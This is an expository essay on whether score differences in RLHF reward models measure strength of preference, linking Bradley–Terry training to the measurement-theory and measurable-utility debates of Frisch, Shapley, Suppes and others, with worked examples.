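# Measurable utility and reward models: whether score differences measure strength of preference

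## What does it mean to read a score difference as a strength of preference?

A reward model is a neural network that gives an answer to a prompt a single number, called its score. Developers of language models train reward models on human judgements about which of two answers is better, then use the scores to steer a language model towards answers that people prefer. The difference between two scores may or may not measure how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. Economists and psychologists argued over a version of this measurement question long before language models existed.

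### From labels to scores

The training data is a large collection of comparisons, in each of which a labeller reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better answer. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, write each comparison as four items: the prompt, the first answer, the second answer, and a label that equals 1 if the labeller finds the first answer at least as good as the second and 0 if not. The data contains nothing else, so a labeller who prefers an answer for its slightly smoother wording leaves the same mark as one who prefers an answer because the other contains a dangerous error.

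Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known training method that starts from such data. Researchers first popularized it on simulated robots and Atari games, where people compared pieces of behaviour, and later applied it to text. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) lists two assumptions behind it: a function that assigns numerical scores to a model's behaviour can express what the user wants, and a machine-learning model can approximate that function. The first assumption already introduces numbers, although the labellers only made choices.

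Training adjusts the network until the answers that labellers chose tend to score above the answers they rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, in which only the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected answer to the same prompt affects the fit. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the fit. The textbook therefore advises against interpreting a raw score as an absolute utility, and recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. The difference between two scores is harder to dismiss as a measure of preference, because training adjusts that difference directly.

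Suppose a prompt has three answers, A, B and C, and a reward model scores them 3, 1 and 0. Suppose also that one person supplied all the labels, so we can set aside the problem of pooling different people's tastes. The score difference is 2 between A and B, and 1 between B and C. What can we learn about that person from these two differences?

### Three readings of a score difference

The most cautious reading uses only the sign of the score difference. If A's score minus B's is positive, A is better than B, and a difference of 0.01 means the same as a difference of 200. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) averages these signs over many pairs to measure agreement with human preferences. The average is bounded and statistically stable, but it discards strength of preference.

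A bolder reading takes the size of the difference to show how often people choose one answer over the other. The usual training method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which an S-shaped (logistic) curve converts a score difference into a choice probability. A difference of 2 then corresponds to choosing A over B about 88 percent of the time, and a difference of 1 to choosing B over C about 73 percent of the time. On this reading, size measures how reliably a choice comes out, not how much is at stake in it. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the distinction with two cases. In one, two answers are identical except that the worse one has an obvious spelling error. In the other, the better answer gives accurate health information and the worse one gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everybody picks the better answer in both cases, so both frequencies are near 100 percent, but hardly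 anyone would call the two improvements equally important.

The third reading, the one at issue here, is the cardinal claim that A is better than B by twice as much as B is better than C. It concerns strength of preference, meaning how much better the person judges one answer to be than another. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) adopt this reading outright in *ResponseRank*, writing that the size of a utility difference "quantitatively represents the preference strength". That sentence directly follows a definition of utility that requires only that better items get higher numbers. The definition supports the first reading but is not enough to support the third.

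Kaufmann and colleagues open their paper by observing that binary choices convey only the direction of a preference. Someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes has not revealed which preference is stronger. Their method therefore adds further evidence to the labels, such as how quickly the person answered. They also explain why one would want the third reading. If a system must choose between a risky action, usually good but occasionally catastrophic, and a safe action with mediocre results, a ranking of the outcomes is not enough to make that choice. It also depends on how much better the good outcome is than the mediocre one, and how much worse the catastrophe is.

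A score difference can also be an exact measure of something other than anyone's strength of preference. If an answer's score is the logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to it, then, as *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* notes, a score difference of log 2 means that the model assigns one answer twice the probability of the other.

### Temperature and the test of meaningfulness

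The standard vocabulary for such problems comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing what they represent. On an ordinal scale, such as the scale of mineral hardness, any change that preserves the order is allowed. On an interval scale, one may only replace each number x with ax + b, where a is greater than 0. This replacement, called a positive affine map, changes only the unit and the zero point. Economists usually say "cardinal" where psychologists say "interval".

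Caldini (2020), in *On the notion of measurable utility*, takes up a comparison with temperature that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had drawn. Temperature was an ordinal quantity as long as people could tell only warmer from colder, and the development of thermometry made it an interval one. Without a thermometer, a person could label three baths 3, 1 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0, since both sets of labels give the same order. A thermometer still leaves a choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, but the two scales are positive affine maps of each other (to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, subtract 32, then multiply by 5/9).

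Converting temperatures between Fahrenheit and Celsius preserves the ratios of their differences but not the ratios of the temperatures themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) illustrates ratios of differences with maximum temperatures of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit on three successive days. The first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95. In Celsius the readings are 15.56, 26.11 and 37.20, so the rises are 10.55 and 11.09, and the ratio is again 0.95. The ratio of two temperatures, however, changes with the scale. The ratio of 110 to 100 degrees Fahrenheit is 1.10, but the same temperatures in Celsius, 43.3 and 37.8, have a ratio of 1.15.

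Suppes and Zinnes generalize the contrast by calling a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth value stays the same under all admissible changes of the numbers. By this test, a statement about a reward model's scores carries information about preferences only if no change of scores that the data allow would alter its truth value.

If the data establish only the preference order (A over B, B over C), every set of numbers that puts A above B and B above C describes the data equally well.

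| Scores of A, B, C | A minus B | B minus C | Ratio of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 11, 7, 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

"A is better than B" is true in every row. "A is better than B by twice as much as B is better than C" fails the test because it is true of 3, 1, 0 but false of 10, 1, 0. In the third row, the step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A, so the order alone isn't enough to determine which preference is stronger, let alone by what factor. Caldini makes this point when he writes that u(x) − u(y) is a well-defined real number for any utility function u, but is meaningless as a difference in utility if u is merely ordinal.

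If the data had ruled out everything except positive affine maps, the second and third rows would be excluded, but rows like the fourth (double each score and add 5) would remain. "Twice as much" would then be a fact about the person. "A is three times as good as B" still would not be, because the fourth row gives A a score of 11 and B a score of 7, and 11 is not three times 7.

If the data contain choice frequencies and the logistic curve is the right one, a sensibly trained reward model would not produce the scores 10, 1, 0 in place of 3, 1, 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 9 corresponds to choosing A over B about 99.99 percent of the time, so those scores fit badly if the person in fact chooses A 88 percent of the time. Even doubling the scores is ruled out, and only adding a constant is allowed, which makes this what Suppes and Zinnes call a difference scale. But this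 establishes only the second reading. The third also requires the premise that equal steps in score are equal steps in strength of preference, and the spelling error and the medical error already make that premise look shaky, at least where nearly everyone agrees. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that real datasets typically hold a single comparison of any two given answers, so nobody has observed the frequency for that pair.

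Suppes and Zinnes insist that we can't tell the type of scale from the numbers alone. We also have to know which relations among the objects the numbers stand for. A reward model's scores might be only ordinal even if they have four decimal places.

### The dispute over measurable utility

Economists faced the same question about utility. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham treated pleasure as a measurable quantity, and nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons used utility functions to give his calculus a mathematical form. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto, and after him Eugen Slutsky, John Hicks and Roy Allen, showed that the theory of consumer demand doesn't need measurable utility, only the consumer's ranking of the available baskets of goods. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) traces how narrowing the concept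 of utility also narrowed the concept of preference. Hicks's 1939 theory cannot express the idea that someone prefers hot chocolate to coffee more intensely than they prefer tea to herbal tea.

Pareto had remarked that a consumer can tell which of two changes, from x to w or from z to y, brings more satisfaction, but he set the idea aside as too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange took it up in 1934 and argued that such comparisons yield a measurable utility. His proof was faulty, but the mathematician Franz Alt supplied a sound one in 1936. Allen objected that no act of choice could express such a comparison, which would have to rest on introspection or on questioning people. Moscati's *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* concludes that cardinal utility grew out of this discussion, during the turn to mere orderings rather than before it. Bentham's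 heirs had wanted a stronger kind of measurement. Lenfant's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, drawing on Moscati's later book, reports that they thought of measurement as counting units, as one does with weight. The dispute resumed after von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a utility function from choices among lotteries. According to *Cardinalist Manifesto*, it peaked in the early 1950s, and the ordinalists had won by the end of the decade. Maurice Allais, who continued to defend cardinal utility, attributed its rejection to "totally unjustified prejudices".

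Baccelli and Mongin split the winning doctrine into three tenets that people tend to run together. The first is that utility functions only represent preferences, the second is that preferences only order the options, and the third is that choices only give an observer information about that order. Someone can reject the second tenet, holding that people prefer some things more strongly than others, and still accept the third, denying that their choices show it. Lange and his followers held roughly this position, as do Kaufmann and colleagues, at least about binary labels. Preference labels are choices, so the third tenet is the obstacle to a cardinal reading of a reward model. Getting past it requires either finding strength of preference in the choices or collecting something besides choices.

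### Two questions for the data

A difference order ranks pairs of alternatives by strength of preference. A typical entry is "A over B is at least as large a gain as B over C". Caldini, generalising work by Ragnar Frisch (1926) and Lloyd Shapley (1975), defines a measurable utility as a function whose values reproduce the preference order and whose differences reproduce the difference order. The first question about any reward model is therefore whether its training data contain a difference order. Ordinary preference labels do not, because the labeller compares A with B, and perhaps B with C on another occasion, but never compares the sizes of the two gains.

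Some recent work also collects data on strength of preference. In the data for *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), each label has a grade of strength, from 1 up to some maximum, and by default the method converts the grades into equally spaced target margins. The researchers chose this equal spacing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem with survey ratings from 1 to 7, where nothing guarantees that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) comes closer to what the definition requires. Its labels record which of two preferences is stronger, which gives part of a difference order, and training pushes the score difference for the stronger preference to be at least as large as that for the weaker one.

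A difference order alone does not fix the scale, as a small example from Suppes and Zinnes shows when adapted to the three answers. Suppose the person adds that A over B is a larger gain than B over C, and we fix the zero and the unit by giving C the score 0 and B the score 1. The new judgement rules out the scores 3, 2, 0 and every rescaling of them. But A can still have any score above 2, such as 3 or 10, so the ratio of the two differences can be any number greater than 1. A fourth answer D, placed between A and B, would settle the ratio if the person found A over D, D over B and B over C to be equal gains. D would then have to score 2 and A would have to score 3, and "twice as much" would be true under every permitted change of numbers. For baths, such an intermediate case is always available because one can mix hot water with cold. The second question is therefore whether the set of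 texts is rich enough, with an answer like D wherever the construction needs one, for a difference order to fix the scale.

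## What did Frisch and Shapley establish?

Pareto had already noticed that pleasure could be measured in equal steps. In a passage that the economist Chipman quotes, he supposes that passing from combination I to combination II pleases a consumer exactly as much as passing from II to III. Passing from I to III then gives twice the pleasure of passing from I to II. The proof of the measurable utility theorem repeats this argument, using equal steps to extend the scale and midpoints to refine it, until every alternative has a number. Much of the proof shows that the next step and the next midpoint exist.

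### How the theorem took shape

The Norwegian economist Frisch (1926) made the first attempt at axioms in *Sur un problème d'économie pure*. He described a person's position by the quantities of goods they own and considered small changes in those quantities. His axioms of the first kind concern changes that start from the same position. The person can always rank two such changes or call them equal, the ranking is transitive, and adding small changes together preserves it. From this ranking an economist can work out the rate at which the person would swap bread for wine at that position, which is enough for most of the theory of exchange. But the economist can't tell from it whether a loaf matters more to the person when their larder is empty than when it is full.

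The axioms of the second kind place the same requirements on changes that start from different positions, so the person can compare the two loaves. Frisch held that only these axioms make utility a quantity. The unit is arbitrary and may differ from one person to the next, so the scale cannot be used to compare one person's utility with another's. He compared this limit to colour vision. Two people may always agree on when to use the word "red", but one person's sensation of red could still be the other's sensation of green.

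Frisch's axioms for adding changes covered only infinitesimal ones, and Baccelli and Mongin class his work as a formalization without a proper axiomatization. Lange's 1934 paper concerned changes of any size. As Caldini restates the result, if a differentiable function represents both the preference order and the difference order, the only other functions that represent both are its positive affine transformations. Lange did not show when such a function exists. Alt gave conditions for its existence in 1936 with seven axioms, which include a condition that amounts to connectedness.

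Suppes and Winet (1955) then gave a list of eleven axioms in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, probably without knowing Alt's paper, which was in German. They assumed that every two alternatives have a midpoint, and in support they cited psychologists who ask people to pick a tone halfway between two others. They also assumed an Archimedean property, which means that finitely many copies of any nonzero difference, however small, will cover any larger one. Their order compares the sizes of differences regardless of direction, so swapping x and y within a pair doesn't change the comparison.

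Shapley (1975), in *Cardinal utility from intensity comparisons*, a report for the RAND Corporation, reached the same conclusion from far fewer assumptions. He assumed that the alternatives form an interval of real numbers, and the midpoints follow from the properties of the interval. Qin and Shubik (2015), in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*, explain that this interval is the range of some ordinal utility function. The theorem therefore turns numbers that only rank the alternatives into numbers whose differences measure strength of preference.

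Caldini replaces the interval with any connected and topologically separable space. This is a smaller step than it looks, because an older theorem of Samuel Eilenberg guarantees that every continuous preference order on such a space has a continuous ordinal utility function, whose values fill an interval. Köbberling (2006), in *Strength of preference and cardinal utility*, had already derived the results known by then as corollaries of a more general one. Caldini's version is the most convenient here because it makes few assumptions and its proof builds the scale explicitly.

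### The definition and the axioms

Let "x over y" stand for having x in place of y. In symbols, the two conditions on a measurable utility u are, for all alternatives x, y, z and w:

- the person finds x at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y);
- the person finds x over y at least as large a gain as z over w exactly when u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w).

Gains can be negative. If y is better than x, then getting x instead of y is a loss, and a small loss ranks above a large one.

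Our running example is Anna, who is comparing jobs that differ only in paid leave. A job can offer any amount from 0 to 40 days a year, including fractions of a day, and Anna always prefers more. We assume she judges the gain from y days to x days by √x − √y, so extra days matter less to her the more she already has. The person measuring her utility does not know this formula and hears only which of two gains she finds larger. The number of days meets the first condition because it ranks the jobs correctly. It fails the second because Anna finds going from 0 to 4 days and going from 4 to 16 equally large gains (both are 2 in her formula), but the differences in days are 4 and 12.

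The theorem requires both orders to be complete and transitive. Anna must be able to compare any two amounts of leave and any two changes in leave, for example a first day off and a rise from 25 days to 36. (She finds them equal.) Completeness is a demanding requirement for the difference order, since many people would have no answer to that question. Pivato (2012), in *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders*, works out when a family of cardinal utility functions, rather than a single one, represents an incomplete difference order.

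Axiom A1, consistency, links the two orders by requiring that x over z be at least as large a gain as y over z exactly when x is at least as good as y. If Anna prefers 16 days to 9, she must also find 16 over 4 a larger gain than 9 over 4. The full set of assumptions also implies a mirror image of this axiom, in which the better alternative stays fixed and the worse one varies.

Under axiom A2, crossover, x over y ties with z over w exactly when x over z ties with y over w. Anna finds 25 days over 9 as large a gain as 16 over 4. By crossover she must then find 25 over 16 as large a gain as 9 over 4, and her formula gives this result, since both gains equal 1. The axiom is obvious for lengths on a ruler, because if two intervals have the same length, their upper ends are as far apart as their lower ends. For preferences it is a substantive claim, because someone could accept the first tie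 and deny the second.

Axiom A3 requires the difference order to be closed, meaning that if a comparison of gains holds for a sequence of alternatives that approach a limit, it also holds at the limit. Suppose that going from no leave to any amount, however small, mattered to Anna at least as much as going from 9 days to 16. The comparison would then hold for a day of leave, an hour, a minute and every shorter time. But it would fail at the limit, where she gets no leave and so gains nothing, so A3 rules out such jumps.

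Caldini records the easy converse of the theorem, that if differences in a continuous utility function represent a difference order, then both orders are complete and transitive and A1, A2 and A3 hold. These conditions are therefore necessary. A utility function can exist without connectedness and separability, which are conditions on the set of alternatives.

### Building the scale

The measurer chooses two amounts that Anna does not find equally good, say 0 days and 4 days, and scores them 0 and 1. The gain between them is the unit. The measurer then asks Anna which amount is as large a gain over 4 days as 4 days is over 0. She answers 16 days, which gets the score 2. A third unit takes her to 36 days, which gets the score 3. The steps stop there because a fourth unit would require 64 days and no job offers more than 40. If the measurer had started in the middle of the range, the same procedure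 would also have given scores to smaller amounts.

Connectedness is first needed in the search for the next step, to guarantee that an answer like 16 exists. Going from 4 days to 40 is a gain of more than a unit, and staying at 4 is a gain of less. The upper collection contains every amount whose gain over 4 days is at least a unit, and the lower collection contains every amount whose gain is at most a unit. By completeness every amount belongs to at least one collection, and by A3 each collection includes its end point. If the lowest amount in the upper collection were above the highest amount in the lower one, connectedness would guarantee an amount strictly between them that belonged to neither. So the two collections must share an amount, which is 16. If the jobs offered only 0 to 10 days or 20 to 40 days, Anna would find 10 too little and 20 too much, and the search would fail.

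Crossover makes the whole-number scores consistent. The step from 16 days to 36 ties with the step from 0 to 4, so by A2 the change from 4 to 36 ties with the change from 0 to 16. Both changes span two steps and have a score difference of 2. Repeating the argument shows that any two changes that span the same number of steps tie, wherever on the scale they start.

To fill the gaps between steps, the measurer asks Anna for the midpoint between 0 and 4 days, the amount for which the gain from 0 to it equals the gain from it to 4 days. She answers 1 day, which gets the score ½. Midpoints exist by much the same argument as next steps, with connectedness again ruling out a gap between the amounts that are too low and those that are too high. The measurer then marks off steps of this new size from 0 and arrives at 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 days. The earlier amounts keep their scores, and the new ones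 fall between them. The measurer then halves the step again.

| Round | New amounts of leave, in days | Their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole steps | 0, 4, 16, 36 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| First halving | 1, 9, 25 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 |
| Second halving | 0.25, 2.25, 6.25, 12.25, 20.25, 30.25 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 |

After n halvings, the amount reached by p steps has the score p/2ⁿ. Halving never reaches some amounts, such as 10 days, but the measurer can narrow down their scores. Ten days lies between 4 and 16 days, so its score is between 1 and 2. After one halving the bounds are 1.5 and 2, after two they are 1.5 and 1.75, after three 1.5 and 1.625, and after four 1.5625 and 1.625. With further halvings the bounds converge on about 1.581, which becomes the score of 10 days.

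Connectedness and A3 together ensure that equal steps eventually pass any given amount and that the halved steps shrink to nothing, so the bounds close. The first result is the Archimedean property that Suppes and Winet had to assume. If equal steps stayed below some amount, connectedness would provide a limit for them to approach, and at that limit A3 would make the gain of an alternative over itself at least one full step, which is impossible because that gain is zero. The halved steps also approach a limit at which the remaining gain is that of an alternative over itself, so they shrink to zero.

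The measurer never asked Anna for a number, but the finished scale gives x days the score √x / 2, which is her formula with a different unit.

### Two claims about uniqueness

"Unique up to positive affine maps" combines two claims, and only one holds without a condition on the alternatives. Caldini states the combination early on as a proposition with no such condition, but proves only the easy half, that if u is a measurable utility, so is a·u + b for any positive a. This half always holds because b cancels out of every difference, and multiplying all differences by the same positive number preserves their order.

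The other half of the result is that every function that works is a positive affine map of the original. Caldini's Theorem 5 establishes this for connected domains, and the construction shows why. A positive affine map can shift and stretch any other function that works until 0 days scores 0 and 4 days scores 1. Its remaining scores are then fixed. Sixteen days must score 2 and 1 day must score ½, because equal gains need equal differences. The score for 10 days must lie between the same converging bounds as before, so it is also the same. The rescaled function therefore matches the original, which means the two differed only by a positive affine map.

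Without connectedness, this half can fail, even with infinitely many alternatives and every axiom satisfied. Suppose that jobs offer either at most 1 day of leave or at least 36, and that Anna's scores run from 0 to 0.5 in the lower group and from 3 to about 3.16 in the upper. Adding 7 to every score in the upper group doesn't affect the size of changes within either group. Changes across the gap all grow by 7, so they keep their order among themselves and remain larger than any change within a group. The new scores therefore represent Anna's two orders exactly as well as the old ones. But going from 1 day to 36 is 5 times as large a gain as going from 0 to 1 in the old scores and 19 times as large in the new ones, and there is no basis in her judgements for choosing between these numbers.

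With a smaller gap, the scale can still be unique. If the jobs offer 0 to 10 days or 20 to 40, the jump from 10 to 20 ties with the jump from 0 to about 1.7, and that tie fixes its size. So uniqueness doesn't require connectedness. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, reports Kaushik Basu's 1982 result that it is enough for the values of the utility function to fill an interval, whether or not the function is continuous. Wakker adds that even this condition is too strong, and gives the rational numbers as an example. They don't fill an interval, but they contain enough equal steps to fix the scale. Without enough equal steps, uniqueness can fail, as it did for the three answers scored 3, 1, 0 and 10, 1, 0.

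### Is separability needed?

Caldini assumes topological separability as well as connectedness. When only the preference order is considered, separability excludes rankings that have no gaps but that no utility function can represent. For example, someone might rank flats strictly by rent and use size only to break exact ties. If rent and size both vary continuously, each rent needs its own interval of utility values to hold the different sizes. There are uncountably many rents, but the real line cannot contain uncountably many separate intervals.

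Given a difference order, the separability assumption appears to be redundant. Wakker proves a theorem closely related to Shapley's for every connected space, separable or not. He replaces consistency and crossover with two other conditions, reversal and concatenation. Reversal requires that if a over b is at least as large a gain as c over d, then d over c is at least as large as b over a. Concatenation requires that larger gains add up to larger gains: if a over b is at least as large as a′ over b′, and b over c is at least as large as b′ over c′, then a over c is at least as large as a′ over c′. Wakker conjectured that Shapley's own version also extends to all connected spaces.

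Caldini's proof also suggests that the theorem need not assume separability. The proof uses separability to show that sequences are enough to describe which alternatives lie close to which, but the construction needs only rising and falling sequences, and these have limits in any connected order. The alternatives with scores of the form p/2ⁿ form a countable set, and by the closing bounds they come arbitrarily close to every alternative. This is what separability means, at least when closeness is defined by the person's own ranking, as it is in Caldini's proof. Since separability follows from the construction, anyone applying the theorem to a new kind of alternative can concentrate on connectedness.

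Connectedness can also have empirical content when combined with other axioms, although Wakker calls assumptions such as continuity on a connected space technical because no finite set of observations could refute them on their own. In his example, a person compares options with three attributes, each at level −1, 0 or 1. The person is indifferent between (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and also between (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). If an option's value were the sum of contributions from its attributes, these two ties would together imply a tie between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), but the person prefers (1, 0, 0). The observations therefore rule out such a sum. A scientist might still think it possible, because none of the observed choices violates completeness, transitivity or the independence of the attributes. The assumption that fails is solvability, the existence of an option that exactly balances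 a given one, which continuity on a connected space implies. Wakker warns that technical assumptions can have empirical content in his theorem on differences too.

### Can anyone observe a difference order?

The theorem converts a ranking of utility differences into a scale, but it does not provide the ranking. The proofs therefore do not resolve Allen's 1935 complaint that no act of choice could express such a ranking. Caldini concedes that nobody yet knows whether researchers can observe and reproduce people's rankings of utility differences.

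Frisch thought that questioning people about choices would be enough in principle. The person imagines being in one position on one occasion and in a different position on another, and chooses between a change on the first occasion and a change on the second. Suppes and Winet proposed an experiment of the same form with real goods. A woman who owns none of six similarly priced household appliances receives a toaster and a floor waxer. She may then swap the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Presumably she makes the swap that brings the larger gain, and a long enough series of such offers would let us compare every difference with every other.

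Donald Davidson, a colleague of theirs, pointed out that the woman is choosing between two pairs, a waffle iron with a waxer or a toaster with a blender. Her choice reveals a difference order only if utility is additively separable, meaning that the worth of a pair is the sum of the worths of its members. The test cannot detect a failure of crossover, because both sides of that axiom lead to a choice between the same two pairs. It can detect a failure of consistency, as when someone prefers a blender to a coffee grinder but wants the grinder once she has an espresso machine. Frisch's choice between occasions also assumes additive separability. Choices can therefore express strength of preference, but only with an assumption about how the worths of separate things combine. Suppes and Winet regarded this as an advantage, since experimenters could test the assumption.

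They also suggested asking how much money someone would pay for each replacement. This requires only that people pay more for larger gains, not that they pay in proportion, so it doesn't assume that utility is proportional to money. They thought some fields needed no behavioural evidence at all, and wrote that for welfare economics "there seems little reason to be ashamed of direct appeals to introspection". This is a somewhat persuasive reply to Allen, who had objected only to deriving such comparisons from choices. However, the theorem needs people to give stable answers, even about which replacements are exactly tied, and they may not do so.

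Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, allows more kinds of evidence. He lists six that might reveal a difference order: survey answers, willingness to pay, choice frequencies, response times, the effort someone makes to get an option, and neural activity. Each needs a premise that links it to strength of preference. He objects to the next step, from the difference order to utility differences, partly because a cardinal scale implies that people's preferences are implausibly precise, as though someone preferred a to b exactly r times as much as c to d. This is not quite fair to the construction, because Anna never states a ratio. The measurer computes it from her comparisons, much as a thermometer turns the height of a column into degrees. But she still has to judge ties precisely, noticing that 16 days is exactly enough while 16 days and one minute is too much.

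Gerasimou's more fundamental objection is to concatenation. He quotes Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1938 that there is "absolutely no a priori reason" for a person's comparisons to obey it. Suppose a parent ranks four schools A, B, C and D from best to worst. She finds A over B a larger gain than B over C, and B over C a larger gain than C over D, but she also finds B over D a larger gain than A over C. If strengths of preference were lengths, this would be impossible, because A over C would combine the two larger gains and B over D the two smaller ones. Gerasimou considers her ranking of these gains perfectly reasonable. It is complete and transitive, but no scores for the four schools can reproduce it.

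He proposes giving each pair of alternatives a number, where only the order of the numbers is meaningful. When A is better than B and B is better than C, the number for A over C must be at least as large as each of the numbers for A over B and B over C, but it need not be their sum. A reward model cannot represent strengths of this kind because it scores answers one at a time, so the score difference between A and C always equals the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C.

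## Where do the distances in a reward model come from?

A labeller who never makes mistakes or changes their mind reveals only a preference order. If some scores fit this person's labels, any increasing transformation of those scores, such as cubing, fits equally well. More labels from the same person would extend the order to more answers but would not determine the distances between scores.

Labellers disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices. The distances in a reward model come from this inconsistency and an assumption about how it depends on the scores.

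### How disagreement sets a distance

The assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The probability that a labeller chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the logistic function. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also gives the standard training loss, which for a single label is

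−log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer).

Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of this loss over all labels. Suppose labellers compare A with B a hundred times and choose A 88 times. The table gives the loss for three possible score differences.

| A's score minus B's | Implied rate of choosing A | Loss on each label for A | Loss on each label for B | Average loss |
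|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.367 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.498 |

As the score difference between A and B grows, the loss on the 88 labels for A falls more and more slowly, while the loss on the 12 labels for B rises faster and faster. The total loss is lowest when the difference is log(88/12), or about 1.99. Without the labels for B, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew, so no finite difference would minimise it. If 27 of the 100 labels were for B, the best difference would be close to 1, and if only 2 were, it would be close to 4.

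A score difference in this model is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller chooses one answer over the other. Odds of 7.4 to 1 for A over B and 2.7 to 1 for B over C multiply to about 20 to 1, so the model predicts that labellers choose A over C about 95 percent of the time. If they chose A over C only 85 percent of the time, the prediction would be wrong, and no scores for A, B and C would fit all three choice rates.

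### The zero and the unit

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not affect the fit, and the constant can be different for every prompt. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than an answer that scores 2 on another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives this as the reason it is hard to set a threshold score above which an answer counts as good.

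The formula also contains a hidden choice of unit. A more general version multiplies the score difference by a factor β, where a high β describes labellers who rarely choose the lower-scoring answer. Doubling β and halving every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Developers set β to 1 by convention, which fixes the unit.

In one derivation of the formula, the noise in labellers' judgements sets the unit of the scores. Each time a labeller looks at an answer, its worth to them is its score plus a random disturbance, and they choose the answer that is worth more at that moment. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly logistic. The difference between two such disturbances has a standard deviation of about 1.81, so a score difference of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation of the labellers'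 noise. If better instructions halved the noise, all score differences would double, even though nobody's preferences had become stronger.

Baccelli and Mongin note that theorists disagree about where the randomness in choices comes from. Suppes and his colleague Duncan Luce attributed it to the act of choosing, while others attribute it to what determines the choice, such as preferences. On the second view, a score represents something like the average of a preference that varies between occasions.

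### Ranking pairs by choice rate

Choice rates supply something that ordinary labels lack, a ranking of pairs. If labellers choose A over B 88 percent of the time and B over C 73 percent of the time, the pair A, B ranks above the pair B, C. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak built a theory of utility on such rankings. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, start from the common experience that people facing the same options do not always choose the same one. One can dismiss this as error or call it indifference, but they treated it as evidence about utility. They define a utility function u by the condition that, for all alternatives a, b, c and d,

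P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

This is the second condition on a measurable utility, with "at least as large a gain" replaced by "at least as high a choice rate". The first condition follows, since a is at least as good as b when it is chosen over b at least half the time. Allen had objected that no act of choice could express a comparison of gains. A long series of choices can at least produce a ranking of pairs with the right form, though it may not rank them by strength of preference. Baccelli and Mongin find that Suppes clearly interpreted his rankings as comparing strength of preference when he worked with lotteries and exchanges of goods, but they are unsure whether he did so for choice frequencies.

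The economist Gerard Debreu gave conditions under which such a utility function exists in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, published in 1958, whose references include Lange's paper, Allen's reply, and the axioms of Suppes and Winet. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, restates the theorem with two conditions. (Davidson and Marschak's version adds a third, on continuity.)

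Debreu's first condition, the quadruple condition, requires that people choose a over b at least as often as c over d exactly when they choose a over c at least as often as b over d. It extends crossover from ties to inequalities. A reward model's own probabilities always satisfy it, because r(a) − r(b) ≥ r(c) − r(d) and r(a) − r(c) ≥ r(b) − r(d) are the same inequality with the terms rearranged. A developer who wants to test the condition therefore has to use how often people chose each answer rather than the trained network's predictions.

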